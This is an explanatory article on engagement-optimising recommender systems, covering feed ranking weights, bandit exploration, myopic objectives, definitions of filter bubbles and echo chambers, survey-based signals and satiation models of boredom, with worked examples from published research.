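# Boredom, filter bubbles and echo chambers from recommender systems that optimise immediate engagement

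## Recommenders, short-term objectives and the terms in dispute

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger catalogue. These systems pick the posts in a Facebook or TikTok feed, the next song on Spotify, the films on a Netflix home page and the products Amazon suggests beside a purchase. They help when there are more items than a user can look through. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in it. Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), cites that figure in arguing that large platforms cannot simply go back to chronological feeds.

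Many recommender systems rank items by the immediate engagement they predict, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. Critics say this bores users with similar items, narrows the range of what they see and hardens their existing beliefs. In public debate, people often use "filter bubble" for all three harms, but the harms have different causes, and a study that finds one may not have tested for the others.

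### From catalogue to feed

Large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. X (formerly Twitter) released the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the description X (2026) issued with an update in May, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search of the whole site. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. Scoring every post on a platform would take far too long, so this early stage usually narrows them to a few hundred, according to Narayanan.

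A larger model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen separate actions. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum turns these predictions into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The system sorts the posts by score and shows those with the highest scores.

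The ranking depends heavily on the weights. In the version Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered for 75, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.05 for the like and 0.027 for the reply, or about 0.08 in total. A provocative remark with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.28, so it ranks well above the photo. Facebook had a similar problem. It had weighted a reshare at 30 times a like, found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

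After ranking the posts, the platform records what the user does with each one. It uses that record to guide the next retrieval and to train later versions of the model. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour influences later recommendations.

X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. It also means that ten versions of the same joke can all score well. A later step lowers the scores of repeated authors, but the description lists no such step for repeated topics.

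### Learning what a user likes

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's taste from the behaviour of others. Amazon's early version paired products that the same customers had bought. A stronger method came out of a contest that Netflix opened in 2006. Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate predictions. The ratings form a table with a row for each user, a column for each film and most cells blank. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a user's numbers by a film's and adding up the products comes close to the known ratings. The same calculation then predicts the missing ratings. One of the numbers may track how funny a film is and how much a user cares about that, but the method needs no such labels. X's retrieval step, with its two matched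 lists, uses a similar idea. A new post has no record of user behaviour, so platforms rely on its content until a record builds up.

Unlike a model trained on a fixed table of ratings, a live recommender has to choose what to recommend while it learns. The standard model of this problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. Like a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts, a bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and learns only from the rewards of those it chose. In a recommender, the options are items and the reward is engagement. A contextual bandit also uses information about the user and the situation, such as the device or the time of day.

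This creates a tension between exploitation, which means recommending what has the best record, and exploration, which means recommending items of uncertain value to learn about them. Suppose Ruth's podcast app has offered her comedy a hundred times, and she played forty of the episodes. It has offered her history twice, and she skipped both. If the app only exploits, it will keep offering comedy. But even if Ruth would play 60% of history episodes, she would skip two in a row 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the app would never collect the data to correct its estimate. Platforms differ in how much they explore, and Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration.

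### What makes a recommender myopic

The word "myopic" has an exact meaning. Let $s_t$ stand for everything relevant about the situation at step $t$: the user's tastes, what the user has recently seen, and what the system has learned so far. Let $a$ be an item and $r_t$ the reward that follows. A myopic recommender picks the item with the highest expected reward now:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\, r_t \mid s_t, a \,]$$

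A far-sighted recommender chooses a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an item to every possible situation, so as to maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first term remains, so the far-sighted rule becomes the myopic one.

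Suppose a gossip show would hold Ruth for 10 minutes today but leave her willing to give the app only 6 minutes on each later day, while a documentary would hold her for 8 minutes today and 8 on each later day. The myopic rule picks the gossip show. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all the later days together have nine times the weight of today, so the gossip show is worth 10 + 54 = 64 and the documentary 8 + 72 = 80. Below $\gamma = 0.5$, the gossip show is worth more. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models the same trade-off. Its "Chocolate" items raise immediate engagement but lower a slowly changing satisfaction that the system cannot observe, and its "Kale" items do the reverse. The model assumes that such items exist and does not establish how common they are. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered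 it over a year.

Myopia does harm only if today's choice affects later rewards. Otherwise, choosing the best item each day also gives the best total. Today's item may change the system's information about the user, how tired the user is of that kind of item, or what the user likes. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, use "myopic" for the link through information alone. Their myopic algorithm recommends the best next item and ignores the value of learning more about the user. In their model, a forward-looking algorithm earns a monopolist less at first and more later, and competition for the user's attention pushes firms back towards exploitation.

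*Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that recommenders in the industry commonly predict the chance of a brief engagement and show whatever scores highest. Narayanan attributes this to measurement. A platform may care about loyalty and revenue over years, but it has no good way to trace those back to one choice of post, whereas every post immediately yields a click or a skip. Large platforms need not be purely myopic, however. A follow, one of the fifteen actions X predicts, is an immediate event with a delayed benefit, so giving it a large weight takes some account of the future. Facebook's formula favoured posts from people close to the user, which Narayanan interprets as a deliberate sacrifice of short-term engagement for long-term satisfaction.

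Optimising over a short horizon and treating tastes as fixed are different faults, though they are easy to confuse. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is awaiting test results. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. Looking further ahead would not fix this, because the system is wrong about what the reader wants now. An app could explore Ruth's tastes with a plan that runs years ahead and still assume they never change, or it could revise its picture of her after every episode and still serve whatever she is most likely to play next.

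A stale profile and a short-term objective need different remedies. In October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests in their own words and can change recommendations within the same session. These controls help with a stale profile, but they don't by themselves lengthen the period over which the system counts engagement.

### Where the terms came from

Concern about personalised media predates recommender feeds. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, looked forward to a "Daily Me", an online newspaper fitted to each reader's interests. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned against the idea in the 2001 book *Republic.com*, and popularised "echo chamber" for online settings where like-minded people hear mostly one another. Sunstein's 2006 book *Infotopia* popularised "information cocoon", now a common term in Chinese research and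 regulation for the narrower range of content people see because of personalisation.

The term "filter bubble" came from the activist Eli Pariser, whose 2011 book of that name opens with two friends searching for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got investment information and the other got news. The anecdote now looks like weak evidence, because three 2018 studies cited in Bruns (2019), *Filter bubble*, found substantial overlap in the search results of people with different politics and interests. Bruns also points out that neither Pariser nor Sunstein clearly defined their terms. The passages from Pariser's book collected in Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, cover four effects, any of which a feed could have without the others: "invisible autopropaganda", the loss of chance encounters, stronger confirmation bias, and the pull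 of sex and gossip.

Researchers had to supply their own definitions of these terms, and they have not agreed on them. Bruns defines an echo chamber as a group whose members choose to connect mainly with each other, and a filter bubble as a group whose members choose to communicate mainly with each other. Neither definition involves an algorithm. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) treats "information cocoon", "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as different disciplines' names for one phenomenon. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the filter bubble a "differing concept" but then uses "echo chamber" for both. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) also brings in boredom, applying "filter bubble" to repeated, homogeneous content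 and listing mental fatigue among its effects.

How a study defines these terms affects what it finds. Albert and colleagues analysed 40 empirical studies of filter bubbles and found that they used the term for three different things: what the system shows, what people do with it, and what people come to prefer. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that studies of ties between similar people often support the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and studies of people's wider media exposure tend to challenge it. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may follow mostly like-minded accounts and still see other views on television.

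Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, conclude that the terms are too muddled for empirical work. They propose that researchers measure what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and then test how each affects the next. The old terms are too widespread to drop, but each can be defined by its place in that loop. From here on, a filter bubble is a narrowed range of items shown to a user because the system selects by inferred preference. An echo chamber is a setting in which repeated exposure to like-minded content reinforces a person's existing beliefs or interests, whether the person or the system selected the content. "Information cocoon" appears only where Chinese researchers or regulators use it.

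Intra-user diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, whereas inter-user diversity is how much average consumption differs between people. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) places every item on a numerical scale of genre. It measures intra-user diversity as the variance of each user's items, averaged over users, and inter-user diversity as the variance of the users' averages. Its index of the filter bubble effect is inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity.

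Suppose Ruth plays episodes at points 1, 2 and 3 on such a scale and a neighbour plays episodes at 7, 8 and 9. Their averages are far apart, each has a narrow diet, and the index is high, at 13.5. If both switch to 4, 5 and 6, the index falls to zero, although each diet is as narrow as before. This change is homogenisation, in which different users come to consume the same items. The index also measures what people consume, which may be wider or narrower than what a system shows them.

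### One listener, three outcomes

Boredom is how satiation feels, and satiation is a decline in enjoyment after repeated exposure that reverses with rest. Suppose Ruth's app plays her the same comedian every morning. By the third week she is skipping episodes she would have enjoyed in the first, although the rest of her home page is as varied as ever. Detecting her boredom would require observing that her enjoyment falls with repetition and recovers after a break.

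Suppose instead that the app rotates its comedians well and Ruth is happy with all of them, but history, jazz and science have disappeared from her screen because she once skipped them. She is in a filter bubble and may never notice. We could detect it by comparing the log of what the app showed her with what it would have shown without personalisation, but not by asking her whether she is satisfied.

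In a final version, her feed still includes cookery, football and music, but every episode about housing argues against rent control, which she already opposed. After two months she is surer of her view. She has been in an echo chamber on that one subject, though she isn't bored and most of her feed is as broad as before. The log cannot establish this, since she might have listened to every episode without becoming surer. Establishing it would require measuring her views before and after, and comparing her with similar listeners who heard something else.

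## What clicks and watch time measure, and what they miss

Planning further ahead helps only if the recommender is optimising the right reward. If that reward is watch time, a recommender that plans a year ahead will try to maximise watch time over the year, whether or not the user is glad of it. Trattner points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. Watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons.

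Economists distinguish between revealed preference, which they infer from what people do, and stated preference, which is what people say they want. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, because it treats a click or a finished video as evidence that the user wanted the item and would like more of the same. This inference is often right, since few people finish a long documentary they don't want to watch, but a platform's logs may look much the same when it is wrong.

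### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of crisps and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped the host would move the bowl out of reach. An empty salad bowl would be clearer evidence of what the guest wanted. The platform in the paper's model aims only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them. Real platforms also have a financial reason to favour time spent, because most social media revenue comes from advertising (ProMarket, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media*, 2025).

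The model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a deliberate self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as what the person really wants. Suppose Ruth's podcast app adds a stream of short clips. Four quantities describe her situation:

- $\bar v$, the value of the content, is what an average clip is worth to her deliberate self while she still wants clips.
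- $W$ is what the same time would be worth to her away from the app.
- $q$, the "span", is the probability after each clip that her deliberate self still wants another.
- $p$, the "moreishness", is the probability that a clip hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes straight on to the next without deciding to.

Ruth opens the app only if, on reflection, she expects the visit to be worthwhile. After a clip that hooks her, she watches the next one whether or not she would choose to on reflection. After any other clip, she decides deliberately whether to continue, and leaves if she has had enough.

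A session therefore has two phases. In the first, she still wants clips. Its expected length is $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$ clips, and each gives her a net gain of $\bar v - W$. In the second, she has had enough but stays for as long as each clip hooks her. This adds $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ clips on average, and each costs her $W$, since she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. If $S$ is her welfare from the session and $T$ is the number of clips she watches, then

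$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, she stays away and both become zero. The platform observes $T$ but not $S$.

With $W = 1$ and invented values for the rest, three different changes to the app have the same effect on engagement:

| Clips in the app | $\bar v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Expected clips watched | Expected welfare |
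|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Clips that hold her interest for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| Clips that are harder to stop watching | 3 | 0.8 | 0.857 | 11 | 4 |
| Padded clips that take longer to get to the point | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |

Each of the three changes lengthens the average session from 6 clips to 11. The first more than doubles Ruth's welfare, and the other two cut it by more than half. In an A/B test, the platform gives a change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. If the test measured only session length, all three changes would look equally successful.

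If the platform keeps making the clips harder to stop, Ruth's sessions lengthen until $p$ reaches about 0.91, when she watches 15 clips on average and her expected welfare is zero. If $p$ rises any further, a visit is no longer worth starting, and she quits. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why some heavy users abruptly delete their accounts.

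The two harmful changes in the table are examples of a general result. Whenever the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises welfare, the engagement-maximising content either is more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

Moreishness is not always bad, because a clip that is hard to turn off may also be more enjoyable. Suppose $\bar v$ is 3 when there is no moreishness and rises by the same amount as $p$, while $q$ stays at 0.8. As $p$ increases, Ruth's welfare rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, when she watches about 6 clips per session. Engagement peaks at nearly 20 clips per session, where her welfare is zero.

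A platform can find out which situation it is in by asking some users how satisfied they were. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. It can also compare satisfaction between short and long sessions. Ruth's average satisfaction keeps rising with session length when the clips hold her interest, but when the clips are hard to stop, it peaks at about 15 clips and then falls. Comparing sessions would miss the padding, though, because Ruth's longer sessions would still tend to be her better ones.

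One could object to treating the deliberate self's preferences as decisive, since a person who resolves to watch only lectures may be wrong about what would make a good evening. The model also does not establish how often real feeds resemble crisps rather than salad.

### What Twitter chose and what its users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how closely the two kinds of preference agree on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adult users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that hid the page and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting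 what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, whether it was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated its leaning, its hostility to the other side and its effect on their view of each side.

The 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues reports 1,730 usable responses, some from people who took part in more than one round. The two timelines being compared shared an average of 2.35 of their ten tweets.

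The results are in standard deviations (SD), which here measure how much participants' chronological timelines differed from one another. Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological one, by 0.47 SD. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would move an average timeline to about the 68th percentile for anger. The engagement timeline's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. Among political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.75 SD.

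Yet participants liked the engagement timeline slightly better overall. Their wish to see more tweets like those in it was 0.06 SD higher than for the chronological timeline. Their behaviour and stated preferences differed on politics, where they rated the tweets the algorithm chose 0.18 SD lower.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore give them a calmer feed that also contains more of what they already believe. Breaking ties in favour of less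 hostile tweets avoided this increase in like-minded content and greatly reduced hostility.

This third timeline is weak evidence of what a platform could do. It drew on a tiny pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already chosen, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit recorded feelings only at single moments, so it cannot show whether they would last.

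### Not all engagement is alike

Later work on the same platform suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others of what people want. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users in late 2024. It compared the values each person professed, such as caring or tradition, with the values a language model detected in posts. It looked only at posts from accounts the person already followed, and measured which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

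People tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between their values and those of the accounts they followed was 0.30, on a scale from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. But the correlation between their values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15. It was more negative for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

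The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. Twitter's 2023 weights, which counted a reply far more heavily than a like, would make this worse. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the evidence on replies is thin because they made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 actions the researchers could analyse. People may also welcome posts that don't match their values. Someone who prizes kindness, for example, may still want to read about cruelty.

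The same contrast between kinds of engagement appears on Pinterest, where users save images to personal boards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined which actions preceded a lasting rise in activity among people who had barely been using the site, about 4% of whom made that change. Clicks were positively associated with the rise at first, but the association turned negative after adjusting for how many items people had seen. Saves and deeper engagement remained positively associated with it. These correlations do not establish that getting people to save more would bring them back more often.

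*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) comes closer to establishing that, with an experiment in which Pinterest favoured items that users were likely to save and later revisit. The number of active users rose by about 0.1%. The change affected only one part of the site, and effects this small are worth pursuing mainly for platforms with very large audiences.

### Asking users directly

Platforms can also ask users what they think of an item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using such surveys. A platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model on the responses to predict how any user would answer for any item, and adds that prediction to the ranking score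 alongside the predicted likes and replies.

These predictions can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Wording also affects the answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is "good for the world". Many choose only the top two points on a five-point scale, which may be why YouTube once offered options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Answers are also scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short questionnaire placed under videos. The answers correlated strongly with what users did afterwards, but there were too few to train a model easily.

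In 2024 several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. There was no clear public evidence of this at the time, but Meta researchers have since supplied some. In *Retentive Relevance*, presented in 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The 63,708 answers predicted next-day return better than engagement did, and better than answers about whether a video matched the user's interests or was worth their time. The advantage was greatest for users with little recorded history. When the researchers used predicted answers to adjust the ranking in a 14-day experiment, retention, engagement and content quality all rose.

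This is good evidence that surveys can add information to clicks, but weaker evidence that using them makes people better off, because users are forecasting their own behaviour. Someone may correctly expect to return to an app they wish they used less. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

Other signals describe the item rather than the user's response to it. Facebook, for example, scores posts for clickbait. When it removed several such quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group after three months. In an experiment described by Northwestern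 University (2026), a feed demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and favoured constructive dialogue. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Many economists would still trust what people do more than what they say. People lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately, and may give the answer that makes them look good. If someone says they want serious journalism but watches celebrity gossip every night, their viewing is arguably better evidence of what they want. On this view, Milli's participants enjoy the political tweets they rated poorly but don't like to admit it.

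Experiments with chronological feeds give this view some support. When Facebook and Instagram moved users to largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed in a seven-week experiment raised engagement and also shifted political opinions.

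Time spent can't show whether a feed has improved, because Ruth's sessions grew equally long whether the clips got better or just harder to stop watching. Retention is better evidence because, in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Platforms told the 2024 workshop that people with chronological feeds also came back less, which suggests that some of them found those feeds less worthwhile. Critics of engagement ranking should concede this. But the comparison was with each platform's full ranking system, which used quality scores as well as predicted engagement. A return visit also implies only that the user expects the app to be better than nothing, and in the model Ruth still opens the app at the point where engagement peaks, though she gains nothing from it.

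The audit's results do not fit well with the suspicion that people answer surveys to look good. Participants trying to appear high-minded would presumably have rejected all hostile tweets, but the timeline built from their answers kept the hostility towards their opponents and dropped the hostility towards their own side. Some may still have adjusted their answers to look better, but overall the answers seem more candid than self-flattering.

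Short-term and long-term behaviour can also conflict. Without the quality scores, Facebook's users were more active after a month but less active after two years, so anyone relying on behaviour must first decide which of the two to trust. Bakhshi and colleagues found that a survey answer predicts the next day's return better than engagement does, which suggests that clicks are not simply a better guide than what users say.

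Changes in ranking seldom have a measurable effect on people's general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on well-being and similar broad outcomes are usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in well-being. Such experiments could miss harm to a small group, or effects that arise only when everyone's feed changes at once, but they make it hard to argue that engagement ranking makes the average user much less happy.

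The evidence favours using surveys to check and correct what a platform infers from behavioural data, which remain far more plentiful than survey answers. But surveys about single items also have a limitation, because they can miss whether people want to see similar items one after another. Ruth might truthfully say after each of ten clips by the same comedian that she would like more like it, without wanting to watch all ten in a row.

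## How repeated recommendations produce boredom

Ratings of single clips can miss satiation, which researchers have studied since at least the 1960s, at first in shoppers. They found that price, design and promotion did not fully explain why shoppers kept switching brands, and that some of the switching was apparently for variety.

Most recommendation algorithms assume that tastes stay fixed. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan et al., 2021) instead models recommendation as a bandit problem in which an item's reward falls each time the system shows it and recovers while it isn't shown.

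### Six mornings with one comedian

In this model every item has a satiation level $s$, which is zero before the user first meets it. Let $u_{t-1}$ be 1 if the system showed the item at the previous step and 0 if it did not. Leaving out random noise, satiation and reward are then

$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = b - \lambda s_t$$

Here $b$ is how much the user enjoys the item when it is fresh. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, so a low $\gamma$ means quick recovery. The number $\lambda$ is how much enjoyment each unit of satiation takes away.

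Suppose Ruth's podcast app picks one episode for her each morning, either from her favourite comedian (A) or from a quiz show (B). For the comedian, $b$ is 10, $\lambda$ is 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. She never tires of the quiz, which is worth 6.8 to her every time. After one morning with the comedian, her satiation is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, so a second episode in a row is worth 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. Her satiation then rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, and a third is worth 7. Over six mornings, four ways of choosing give these results:

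| Rule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A 10 | A 8 | A 7 | A 6.5 | A 6.25 | A 6.125 | 43.875 |
| Best item today, tracking satiation | A 10 | A 8 | A 7 | B 6.8 | A 8.25 | A 7.125 | 47.175 |
| Alternate, starting with A | A 10 | B 6.8 | A 9 | B 6.8 | A 8.75 | B 6.8 | 48.15 |
| Best possible plan | A 10 | B 6.8 | A 9 | B 6.8 | B 6.8 | A 9.375 | 48.775 |

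The app would always choose A if it predicted that Ruth would enjoy each show as much as she had on average in the past. Tracking her satiation adds 3.3 points, even if the app still optimises only for the current day. Planning all six days together adds another 1.6. In this example, ignoring satiation loses about twice as many points as planning only one day at a time.

The difference persists if the mornings go on indefinitely. Choosing the comedian every morning eventually yields 6 points a day, less than choosing the quiz every morning. The short-sighted rule that tracks satiation settles into a repeating cycle of the comedian twice and the quiz once, which averages 7.41 points a day, while strict alternation averages 7.73.

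After ten episodes of the comedian in a row, Ruth's average enjoyment would slip just below 6.8, and an app that relied on averages would switch to the quiz. Its data would not distinguish her boredom from dislike, so if it never explored, it would never switch back, even though four mornings without the comedian would restore her enjoyment to about 9.75.

Boredom tends to reduce engagement because bored people skip things and leave. A platform that aims only to maximise engagement therefore has a reason to prevent boredom, as long as its system can detect satiation and optimises over a long enough period. That aim doesn't give the platform a reason to prevent a narrow feed that keeps its users content.

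### When the best item now is also the best plan

Researchers often call a myopic recommender "greedy". Leqi and colleagues prove that a greedy recommender is optimal when every item has the same $b$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ and there is no noise. In that case it also produces variety, because it cycles through all the items.

Each pair of showings of the same item reduces total enjoyment by $\lambda\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between them. With the comedian's numbers, the loss is 2 points for two episodes on consecutive days and 1 point if there is a day between them, and it halves again with each further day. If all items are equally good when fresh, the only way to raise the total is to spread out the showings of each item as far as possible, which a regular cycle does. Greedy choice produces the same cycle because the item shown least recently is always the most enjoyable,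 so the system does not need to know how fast the user tires.

When items are unequal, the most enjoyable item today may still need rest. On the second morning, the comedian is worth 8 and the quiz 6.8, so the greedy rule picks the comedian and gains 1.2 points over the quiz. But that lowers the comedian's value on the third morning from 9 to 7. The rule switches to the quiz only once the comedian is worth less than the quiz, which is later than it should.

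How much this matters depends on how enjoyment recovers with rest. Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica proved in 2018, for a related model, that greedy choice earns at least half the best possible total if each extra step of rest adds no more enjoyment than the step before. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) shows that no such minimum is guaranteed without that condition. Suppose a show is worth 1 after any break but only 0.01 if it comes twice running, and the only alternative is worth nothing. Greedy choice keeps repeating the show, since 0.01 is better than nothing, and earns 1.99 points in 100 steps, while alternating between the two earns 50.

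Laforgue and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence in their model is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. Planning a few steps ahead may be enough, though. If Ruth's app planned two mornings at a time, it would score 48.725, and three at a time would give the best total of 48.775. In a larger test by Leqi and colleagues, with five items and 30 steps, the exact plan took 1,610 seconds to compute, while plans made in blocks of up to 15 steps took less than two seconds each and earned a similar total.

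### Finding out how quickly someone tires

A real system has to estimate $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ from users' responses. Leqi and colleagues propose an algorithm that begins by showing each item many times in a row and recording how far the reward falls. If Ruth's enjoyment of the comedian goes 10, 8, 7, the fall after one repeat is 2, which equals $\lambda\gamma$. The total fall after two repeats is 3, which equals $2\gamma + 2$, so $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 4. When responses are noisy, the algorithm needs many more repeats.

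With this method, the system has to bore people to learn how easily they get bored. Leqi and colleagues prove that the loss from learning, measured against a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, grows more slowly than the number of recommendations, so the average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero. But the model does not let users leave, so this result does not account for someone who deletes the app in the first week.

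The model also treats items as independent. Someone who has eaten too much pizza at one restaurant probably does not want pizza from another, and Ruth may be tired of comedians in general. A recommender could apply the equations to genres instead of single items, but then it would need a way to group similar episodes. If the categories are too broad, the app will withhold episodes that would have felt fresh, and if they are too narrow, it will replace one comedian with another who tells similar jokes.

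Finally, enjoyment in this model starts to fall with the first repeat. That is wrong for music or fiction that people need time to get into, and for tastes that form only through exposure. Two other models allow for these cases.

### Recent history and changing states

*Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (Warlop, Lazaric and Mary, 2018) makes the reward for each genre or other option depend on a "recency" score. The score adds 1 if the system chose that option one step ago, 1/2 if two steps ago, 1/3 if three steps ago and so on, up to a fixed number of steps. If each step is a day and Ruth heard comedy yesterday and three days ago, comedy's recency is 1 + 1/3. The expected reward is a polynomial in this score, so as the score increases, the reward can fall steadily, or rise and then fall.

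They fitted the model to MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Average ratings for comedies, action films and thrillers fell as recency rose. Drama ratings rose at first and fell only after people had rated many dramas in a short time. A curve fitted the drama ratings well, but a straight line could not fit them at all.

These curves are consistent with boredom, but other things could cause them. The dates in MovieLens record when people rated a film, which may be long after they watched it. People also chose the films themselves. Someone who starts with the comedies that look most promising will reach weaker ones later, and may rate them lower without being tired of comedy.

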